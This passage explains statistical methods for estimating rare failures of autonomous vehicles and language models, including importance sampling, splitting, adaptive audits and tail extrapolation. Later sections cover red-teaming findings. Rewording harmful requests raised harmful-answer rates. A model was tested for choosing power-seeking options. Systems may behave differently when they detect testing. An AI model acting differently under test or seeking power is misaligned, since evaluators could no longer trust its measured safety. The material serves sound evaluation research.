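If real and simulated results are equally variable, the variance of their difference is below Var(F) only when their correlation ρ is greater than 0.5. With a weaker correlation, subtracting the simulated result adds more noise than it removes. Using control variates with a smaller β avoids this loss, but the gain is then tiny. Luo and colleagues tested how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, and found a correlation of only 0.07 between real and simulated results. Adding 400 simulated runs to 200 paired ones reduced the variance by 0.3%.

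Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to about 0.62. They equate the improvement with 38% more real tests. But they had to set aside 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs for training, and the variance fell by only about 6% overall. About 13 more real tests would have had the same effect.

Both methods also assume that the paired scenarios are a random sample from real use. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect data from interesting or dangerous situations instead, and would then have to correct for that choice.

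Rare failures are difficult here too. Suppose a car fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios both on the road and in the simulator, and half of its road failures also occur in the simulator. The correlation is then about 0.5, so the simulator could save at most a quarter of the real tests. But the developer would first have to measure that correlation, and a few hundred paired runs would probably contain no real failures, leaving no variation for the simulator to predict. Luo and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to estimate average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

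## Searching for rare failures and correcting for the search

A failure that happens once in 100,000 scenarios takes a long time to measure, even in a simulator. With n independent runs drawn from the operational profile, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of θ, is

relative standard error = √((1 − θ)/(nθ)) ≈ 1/√(nθ)

For a failure rate θ of 1 in 100,000, reducing the relative standard error of the estimate to 10% takes 10 million runs, about 100 of which will fail. If each run takes a minute, one computer needs 19 years. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) describes running simulations for about a month to compare image-recognition models with 99.99% accuracy.

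Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. A tester can avoid most of them by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real use, then correcting the result.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the operational profile and q(x) the altered distribution from which the tester draws scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

θ = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

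The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The tester therefore runs n scenarios from q and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)

Suppose a braking system always fails in the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a van at night, and never fails otherwise. This situation occurs in 1 of 100,000 scenarios, but the tester makes it occur in 1 run out of 10. Each failure has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/10), or 1/10,000. In 900 runs the tester can expect 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 × (1/10,000)/900, or 1 in 100,000, the true failure rate. The relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)), or 10%, so 900 runs give the same precision as 10 million plain runs.

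The variance of the estimate shows which altered distribution is best:

variance = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)² · f(x)/q(x) − θ²]

Corso and colleagues point out that the variance is zero if q(x) = p(x) · f(x)/θ. Every run would then be a failure with a weight of exactly θ, so a single run would give the answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing θ and every failure, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of scenarios, adjusts q to make the failures it found more likely, and repeats. Such methods need many failures to learn from, which are hard to collect when failures are rare.

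The weights also have to be similar. Suppose θ is still 1 in 100,000, but half of it comes from each of two kinds of failure:

| How often q produces the first kind | How often q produces the second kind | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 900 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 25 million |

In the last row, importance sampling needs more runs than plain sampling because q produces the second kind of failure one-fifth as often as real use does. Owen (2018) says in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, that the method can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an infinite variance.

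### When the search misses a kind of failure

Suppose the same braking system also fails when the sun is low and the road is wet, which happens in 1 of 20,000 scenarios. The true θ is then 6 in 100,000. If the search found only the van scenario, q never produces a low sun, and the 900 runs still give an estimate of 1 in 100,000 with a reported error of 10%. More runs would reduce the reported error but not correct the estimate, because the tester calculates both from the failures that appeared. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that importance sampling can dangerously underestimate risk without any diagnostic revealing it.

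One precaution is to keep drawing some scenarios from the operational profile. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this puts a ceiling on the weights. If a share α of the draws comes from the search's distribution s(x) and the rest from the profile, then

q(x) = α · s(x) + (1 − α) · p(x), so w(x) ≤ 1/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. But only about 450 of the 900 runs now come from the profile, and the chance that any of them produces the low-sun failure is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁴⁵⁰, or about 2%. If one does, that failure has a weight of 2 and adds 2/900 to the estimate, which jumps to about 1 in 450, or 37 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once has about a 98% chance of getting roughly the same low estimate as before, a sixth of the true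 risk.

By the rule of three, a test needs about 60,000 draws from the profile to have a 95% chance of encountering the low-sun failure at least once. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of draws needed to measure failures that a search has found, but on its own it does not reduce the number needed to rule out others.

### Bounds that allow for missed failures

A confidence bound can take this into account. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit on θ for a defensive mixture:

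limit = estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7 · ln(2/β) · W/(3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, β is the permitted chance that the limit is too low, and W is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α). The last term, which accounts for failures that the search missed, remains even if no run fails. In the braking example, with 900 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this term is 1.9%, so the limit, though valid, would be far too high to be useful.

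Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control has to brake for the car in front. They began with the speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². They used a statistical model to choose new test conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, and to draw a shape around the likely failures. They estimated the true failure probability as 0.00845 from 100 million runs with plain sampling. Ten times as many runs brought their limit about ten times closer to this value, while plain sampling got only about three times closer.

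The second system was a small four-rotor drone that had to stay between two heights for five seconds. The shape drawn around its failures missed some of them, so the researchers took 85% of the draws from the profile. After a million runs, their limit was 0.0138 with 99.9999% confidence, slightly closer to the true value of about 0.0137 than the 0.0143 from plain sampling.

Both systems failed in about 1% of runs. For much rarer failures, the comparison reverses. If θ is 1 in 100,000 and half of a million runs come from the profile, the 95% limit is about 2.7 in 100,000, of which the last term contributes 1.7. A million plain runs with the expected ten failures would give a limit of 1.7 in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the last term is at least 8.6/n for any α, while the rule of three gives 3/n.

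Neither study system had a physical counterpart in the tests, and the only check was against plain runs in the same simulator. DNV, the assurance company where one of the researchers works, acknowledges in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the bound depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate operational profile.

Another approach encloses the failures in a larger set and bounds that set's probability. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) trains a neural network to separate failures from passes, then expands the predicted failure set until it should contain every failure. If the network separates them poorly, the upper bound on the failure probability is higher than necessary but still valid.

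The tester needs some reason to believe that no failure lies outside the set. For pedestrian braking, the reason might be that a shorter distance or a higher speed never makes a collision less likely. If a car travelling at 30 miles per hour stops for a pedestrian 90 feet away, the tester can then assume that it also stops at a lower speed or for a pedestrian further away. This assumption is plausible for brakes but much less so for a camera, which may detect a pedestrian at 60 feet and miss the same person at 50 because of glare. Arief adds that the enclosing set can become very loose when many variables describe a scenario, and that it may be hard to guarantee that the set contains every failure.

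### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting, also called subset simulation, does not need a separate model of where failures lie. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For pedestrian braking, this could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. In an invented example with five stages:

| Stage | Smallest gap | Share of the stage's runs that come this close | Probability in real use |
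|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 feet | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Under 6 feet | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Under 3 feet | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Under 1 foot | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Collision | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The tester draws scenarios from the operational profile and keeps the 10% with the smallest gaps, all 12 feet or less. For the next stage, the tester copies these scenarios and makes small random changes to their speeds, distances and timing. The tester rejects any change that takes the gap above 12 feet, and accepts the others by a rule that preserves the scenarios' relative frequencies in the profile. The 10% with the smallest gaps then go on to the next stage. Multiplying the shares from the five stages gives the failure probability, 0.1⁵.

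With N independent runs per stage, the relative variance of each share is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, so the five stages together have a relative variance of about 45/N. A 10% error therefore takes 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. For a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, seven stages of 6,300 runs, or 44,100 in total, would be enough, while plain sampling would need a billion. Real applications need more runs because the altered copies resemble the scenarios they came from.

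Splitting can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose low sun makes the camera lose the pedestrian completely in some scenarios, so the car either stops with plenty of room or does not brake at all. Few low-sun scenarios would survive the first stage, because few produce a near miss. The later stages would mostly contain altered van scenarios, and small changes would not turn those into low-sun ones.

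In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual shift towards dangerous scenarios. Their method also calculates which small change would bring the system closer to failure, and uses a neural network to make successive stages overlap more. They gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs and repeated each estimate ten times. The table gives the typical error as a share of the true failure probability, calculated from their mean squared errors:

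| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first driver | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second driver | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well for the rockets, where 100 numbers described the wind gusts during each landing. It did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures formed a very irregular region. Other researchers had formally verified that car's controller for a range of starting positions, but only with a starting speed of zero. Tiny random starting speeds produced the failures in the table.

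The two racing programs had almost the same average score over ordinary runs, 903 and 899, so the averages did not show that one failed catastrophically more than twice as often as the other.

Like Dietrich and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues checked their results only by plain sampling in the same simulator. They used 50 million runs for the hill-climbing car and the rockets but 2 million for the racing cars, because each racing run took up to a minute. The second racing program failed about 19 times in those 2 million runs, so even this check leaves its true failure probability uncertain by roughly a quarter.

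### Accelerated driving tests

Traffic is a difficult case for importance sampling because a scenario contains many decisions. The weight of a whole scenario is the product of the weights of every decision that the other drivers make:

w = Π p(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here uₖ is what the other drivers do at moment k, and sₖ is the position and speed of every vehicle at that moment. Suppose a nearby driver cuts in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each moment, and the tester raises it to 1 in 10. Each moment without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. After 100 such moments, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the run's weight is about 37,000, so a few such runs could dominate the estimate.

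Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by altering very few decisions. Nearly all the simulated drivers behave as recordings of real traffic suggest. One of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments, with a probability that a neural network has learned by trial and error. The weight is exactly 1 at all other moments. The training also skipped the more than 99% of moments when no action by another driver could plausibly cause a crash.

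On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million 400-metre tests in unaltered traffic. It crashed about once in 310 tests in the altered traffic, and the weights then corrected for the difference. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. About 9,300 tests would have been enough if all the crashes had had equal weights, so the uneven weights raised the number needed roughly tenfold.

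An earlier version of the training shows how a search can hide failures. It penalized crashes that had large weights, because large weights make the estimate less precise, and it learned only from traffic generated by its own network. The network could therefore improve its score by no longer producing the crashes that were hardest to measure. The altered traffic contained more crashes as training went on, yet the corrected crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule.

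They detected the error because they also ran about 234 million plain tests for comparison. At the measured crash rate, those tests would contain about 37 crashes, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 27% either side of the estimate. The comparison can reveal a large underestimate, but probably not one of 10% or 20%.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks. A radio link sent the car the positions of virtual vehicles around it, which reacted to its movements. They estimated the crash rate to the same 30% precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, where plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The tests checked the car's planning, steering and brakes in the real world, but not its sensors. The researchers also simplified the traffic model, because the full version would still have required around 10,000 laps. The results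 therefore apply to simplified traffic, and checking them with more than 20 million plain tests was not feasible.

### Auditors who choose each test after seeing the last

Methods such as importance sampling require a known probability for every scenario, but people who test language models often choose questions as they go. They try a few, notice a weakness, ask more of the same kind and stop when they are convinced. Such an audit can't estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor looks for difficult cases. An ordinary significance test would also mislead, because an auditor who repeats it after every answer and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject any model, however good.

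Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show which claims such an audit can support. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and on which the model's accuracy is below a required level. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
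- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m tests, the auditor's strategy will home in on failure modes and keep choosing them from then on.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor places bets against it, starting with a stake of 1. Suppose the required accuracy is 85%, and the auditor bets that accuracy on some group of questions is only 55%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.45/0.15, or 3. A right answer multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the bet is fair, since the average multiplier is

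0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 1

If the model is better than that, the auditor loses money on average. In a fair or unfavourable game, the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor changes groups after every answer and stops at any time. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor can reject the hypothesis about the model with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. Four wrong answers and three right ones would be enough, because 3⁴ × 0.65³ is about 22.

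The auditor can choose any group but has to draw the question from it at random, because picking the hardest question would bias the bet against the model.

A badly chosen bet can miss a real weakness. If accuracy on the group is 75%, the bet on 55% shrinks the stake by about 5% per question. A bet on 75% would grow it by about 3% per question and reach 20 after roughly 90 questions. The best version of the method therefore re-estimates the accuracy after each answer. It also divides the initial stake among many possible starting times to limit the damage from losses while the auditor is still exploring.

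A model can pass only if the test rejects the auditor's hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully test this hypothesis before the budget of m tests is spent, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed. After that, the auditor switches to betting in the model's favor. If the bet is that accuracy on the chosen groups is 95% rather than 85%, the model needs at least 27 correct answers to pass.

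A pass shows only that this strategy did not find a lasting weakness. For a pass to support the claim that no failure mode exists, the strategy must be one that would eventually find any that existed. A weak auditor also tends to pass a model sooner. In the experiments, auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that had a failure mode, while auditors that learned from earlier answers found it more often.

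Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated answers, so they knew where the weakness was. An auditor who knew the model was weak at chemistry could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 questions. In the second experiment, a language model had extracted information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was below the required 83% in 11 of them. The automated auditor was not given the categories' scores, but it learned to test the weak ones more often. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was tested was −0.84.

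These weaknesses are far more common than 1-in-100,000 failures, and the auditors were programs rather than people. Also, if the auditor has to write the test questions, the result applies to that mix of questions, which may differ from the mix in real use.

The same bets can support a limit on a rare failure probability if the tests come from the operational profile. Suppose an assessor wants to show that θ is below 1 in 10,000 and bets that the system never fails. Each pass multiplies the stake by 1/0.9999, so the stake reaches 20 after 29,956 passes, the same number the classical method requires. However, a single failure loses the whole stake. If the assessor instead bets on a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, each failure only halves the stake, but reaching 20 takes about 59,900 passes without a failure and about 13,900 more for each failure. With this bet, a developer who sees a failure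 can keep testing and still claim 95% confidence when the stake reaches 20.

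## Extrapolating from near failures to failures not yet observed

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a failure happens by producing it many times in a simulator. A record from real roads may contain no failures, only near failures. A count of passes and failures doesn't distinguish a car that misses a pedestrian by a tenth of a second from one that misses by ten seconds, so an assessor needs a graded measure, such as the time gap between car and pedestrian. If gaps become rarer in a regular way as they approach zero, the assessor can extend the pattern to zero and estimate how often the car will hit someone.

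### Near-miss measures

Road-safety researchers often use one of two time measures. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. For either measure, a value of zero or less means a collision.

Older methods multiplied the number of near misses by a fixed ratio to estimate the number of crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko object in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* that this assumes the same risk at every location. A near miss at a fast junction may be much more likely to become a crash than one at a slow junction. Extreme value theory instead estimates the ratio at each location from how the near misses there vary, without using crash records. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle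 Trajectory Generation* (2023) calls it the most common approach.

### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample. To apply it to time gaps, the assessor reverses their sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and a value of zero or above means a crash.

One form of the theory uses the most dangerous value in each block of time, such as a day. He and colleagues state the central result. Suppose the values are independent and come from the same distribution. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the blocks grow, that shape must be the generalised extreme value distribution:

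G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

G(x) is the chance that the maximum in a block is at most x, so the chance of at least one crash in the block is 1 − G(0). The parameter μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail.

Using only the worst value per day wastes data, because the second-worst value on one day may be more dangerous than the worst on another. The other form uses every value beyond a threshold. If the threshold is extreme enough, the amount y by which values exceed it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

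P(exceedance > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the first formula, but σ differs. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the probability falls by the same proportion with each equal increase in y. A positive ξ gives a longer tail, and a negative ξ gives one that ends at y = σ/|ξ|.

### From near misses to a crash rate

Suppose an assessor records 100,000 encounters in which a driverless car and a pedestrian cross paths, and none ends in a collision. In 100 of them, the gap is less than one second, which the assessor uses as the threshold. The fitted σ is 0.2 seconds and the fitted ξ is 0. A collision means a gap of zero, one second below the threshold, so y is 1. The estimated chance that an encounter below the threshold ends in a collision is then e^(−y/σ) = e^(−5), or 0.67%. Since 1 encounter in 1,000 falls below the threshold, the estimated failure probability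 per encounter is 0.001 × 0.0067, or about 1 in 148,000.

This table shows what happens if ξ changes while σ stays at 0.2 seconds:

| Shape, ξ | Gaps under half a second, per 100 near misses | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 31 |

When ξ increases from −0.1 to 0.1, the collision rate rises almost eighteenfold, but the number of gaps under half a second rises only from 6 to 11. A sample of 100 near misses cannot reliably distinguish these two values of ξ. At ξ = −0.2, the tail ends exactly at the point of collision, so the formula gives a failure probability of zero.

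With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. A higher ξ usually comes with a lower σ in the fit, which partly cancels the effect, but the estimated collision rate is still uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction. With a million encounters and 1,000 near misses, that factor falls to about 1.8, but by then the car would probably have had about seven collisions, which the assessor could have counted instead. At this failure rate, analysing the near misses improves the estimate about as much as having 1.8 times as many encounters would. The advantage over counting is greater for rarer failures, but estimating their rate also requires extrapolating further beyond the data.

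A near-miss threshold that is too mild lets ordinary traffic influence the fit, and one that is too strict leaves too few near misses to fit. Analysts usually look for a range of thresholds over which the fitted parameters hardly change.

### Predictions compared with recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this kind of prediction at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of morning rush-hour traffic at each junction, fitted a generalised Pareto tail to the times to collision, and compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. Each junction had between one and eight crashes over those three years.

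The simulated human drivers followed fixed rules in one set of simulations, and a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled them in the other. The rule-based drivers' near misses gave no usable predictions, because the fit was invalid at four junctions and predicted no crashes at the fifth. Earlier, more successful studies had adjusted the rules to local traffic. Liu and colleagues did not, because a planner cannot do that for a junction that does not exist yet.

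The learned drivers did better. When the researchers fitted a tail to each of the five simulated hours and averaged the five predictions, the average fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. When they combined the hours and fitted a single tail, the prediction fell within the interval at only three. At one junction with an actual rate of one crash a year, the first method predicted 1.79 and the second 0.01. At another, the combined tail stopped about 0.2 seconds short of a collision and so predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two in three years.

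Five correct predictions out of five is also weaker evidence than it seems. With so few crashes, the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would have fallen within all of them. A guess of one crash a year everywhere would have averaged an error of 0.53, slightly less than the two methods' 0.61 and 0.56. But both methods did identify the junction with the most crashes, which had 2.67 a year. They predicted 4.25 and 2.11.

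Some of the agreement may be luck. The researchers scaled up rush-hour traffic to all 8,760 hours of the year, and police records leave out many crashes. Both should make the predictions higher than the recorded rates.

Filming near misses on real roads avoids the simulator's errors but takes longer. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed eight hours of traffic at each of several junctions in Indiana and found a "promising relationship" between their estimates and recorded right-angle crashes, although the estimates were very uncertain. A simulation suggested that a few weeks of filming would give about the same precision as three years of crash records.

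### Rare harmful answers from language models

If a language model receives a billion queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day. A test of 1,000 queries would probably find none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures by giving each query a graded measure of risk.

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a single response to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. The few queries with the highest p often account for most of the risk, and a larger set of queries will usually include some with a higher p.

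Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1 in n queries has a score above ψ, and a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. In an invented example, the forecast works as follows:

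| Number of queries, n | Level of p that 1 in n queries exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the riskiest query's odds of producing a harmful answer, when those odds are written as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, but under the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries should include one that produces a harmful answer at least a tenth of the time.

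The straight line amounts to fixing ξ at zero for the scores. This removes the parameter that caused so much uncertainty in the road example, but the accuracy of the forecast then depends on that assumption. General theory also allows positive and negative values of ξ. The researchers expect zero partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the main support for it comes from their experiments.

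The main experiment used 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, with small samples of the queries used to forecast the risk in larger ones. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a range of test and forecast sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest p among the queries were within a factor of ten of the true value.

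Those forecasts of the highest p were wrong by an average factor of about 50. If 72% were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Many of these errors were in tiny probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

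The straight line had a larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a given level of p when none had done so in the test. Its average error was a factor of 6 or 7, while the bell curve's was at least 2,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if every p is small. Forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

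The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were wrong by only about 15% on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not show what it would do in a real job.

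Jones and colleagues write that forecasts for billions of queries need "only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". That seems too optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, while their experiments covered a factor of at most about 1,000. In one application, their forecasts also tended to be too high, more so the further they extrapolated. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if users adapt to the model.

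### Estimating each query's risk with fewer answers

To calculate p quickly, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one exact harmful answer. A model can express the same content in many ways, so this figure is lower than the probability that it gives the harmful content in any wording. They also ran a smaller test on 10,000 queries, sampling at least 100 answers to each. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute.

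Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they need. They sample from an altered, less safe version of the model, then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in five. A sample of 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while a sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 100.

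Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. Importance sampling with only 500 or 1,000 answers generally matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10,000. For flattery and invented facts, it was also at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size.

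The comparison is less certain for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 plain answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers left out requests that produced no harmful plain answers, so the comparison does not check the lowest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes affect both methods.

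As with road scenarios, the estimate misses any kind of harmful answer that the altered model never gives. Mixing in the original model's choices at each word makes every such answer possible, but it doesn't keep the weights small the way mixing whole scenarios does. With an equal mix, each word can multiply the weight by up to two, so a 20-word answer could in principle have a weight of about a million. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside assessors often lack.

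A request's wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. Plain sampling confirmed the general effect. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 requests 100 times each, 11% of the original requests led to at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a topic.

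To predict the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n queries has a p above a chosen level τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ. If 1% of the test queries have a p above τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does too is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as test queries, the predictions matched the other 70% well.

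Unlike the straight-line method, this calculation does not extrapolate the tail. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries is above τ, it predicts no risk for any number of new queries. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still be above τ, and at that rate, the remaining 5,400 or so would almost certainly include one. The remaining queries were also similar to the test queries, because with a random split, nearly every request would have some of its 25 rewordings in both groups. The result therefore does not show how well the method predicts the risk from unfamiliar topics. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of p in the straight-line forecast, which would combine a better measure with a method that can extrapolate beyond the test.

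### Failures that do not lie on the tail

Extrapolating the tail of a distribution assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near failures. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as assuming that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. The assumption is plausible when a car brakes slightly too late, because braking a little later would have caused a collision.

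A sudden software fault can make this assumption false. In the invented road example, suppose a fault cancels the braking command in 1 of 100,000 encounters, always with a pedestrian directly in the car's path. The car then hits the pedestrian, but it brakes as before in every other encounter. The near misses stay the same, and so does the estimate of 1 in 148,000. But the true failure probability is now about 1 in 60,000, about two and a half times the estimate. The assessor has a 37% chance of recording 100,000 encounters without seeing the fault. The rule-of-three upper limit for such a record, 1 in 33,000, would still be above the true probability.

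The Leeds simulations contain a more extreme case. At the junction with the most recorded crashes, extrapolating from the learned drivers' near misses gave an estimate of two to four crashes a year. But the same drivers crashed 27 times in the five simulated hours, which scales up to 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained too few crashes for it to learn how people cause them. The near misses gave the better prediction for human drivers, but if the learned drivers had been the system under test, the estimate would have understated their crash rate by a factor of more than 10,000.

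Near misses can also lead an assessor to overestimate the risk. A driverless car may deliberately pass close to a barrier while keeping full control. If the assessor counts those passes as near misses, the fitted tail may predict collisions that the car would always avoid.

Language models can have sudden failures too. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer, while the model handles similar phrases safely. A test of 900 queries has less than a 2% chance of including the phrase, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly come from other queries. The chance that at least one of 90,000 queries contains the phrase is 83%.

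Assessors can check part of the assumption by setting aside the most severe near misses and predicting them from the milder ones. In the road example, they could fit the tail to gaps between half a second and one second, then compare the predicted number of smaller gaps with the number recorded. A poor match would show that the tail changes shape before the point of collision. This check would not detect the braking fault, because that fault produces no near misses.

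## When test results do not carry over to use

A failure rate measured in tests carries over to use only if each scenario occurs as often as it did in the tests and the system responds to it in the same way. A new city or a determined attacker changes how often scenarios occur. A software update changes how the system responds, and a system that detects that it is being tested may respond differently.

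### Limits on the effect of distribution shift

Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario in the tests and p′(x) its probability in use. The missing mass allows for new kinds of scenario only while the two distributions are the same. If they differ, an assessor can measure the difference by the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |p′(x) − p(x)|

D is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of scenarios. The scenarios in which the system fails are one such set, so

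θ in use ≤ θ in the tests + D

Suppose the tests support a limit of 1 in a million and D is 0.001. The limit in use is then 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it, because nearly all of it comes from D.

Another limit uses ratios. If no scenario is more than G times as frequent in use as in the tests, each term in the sum for θ grows at most G-fold:

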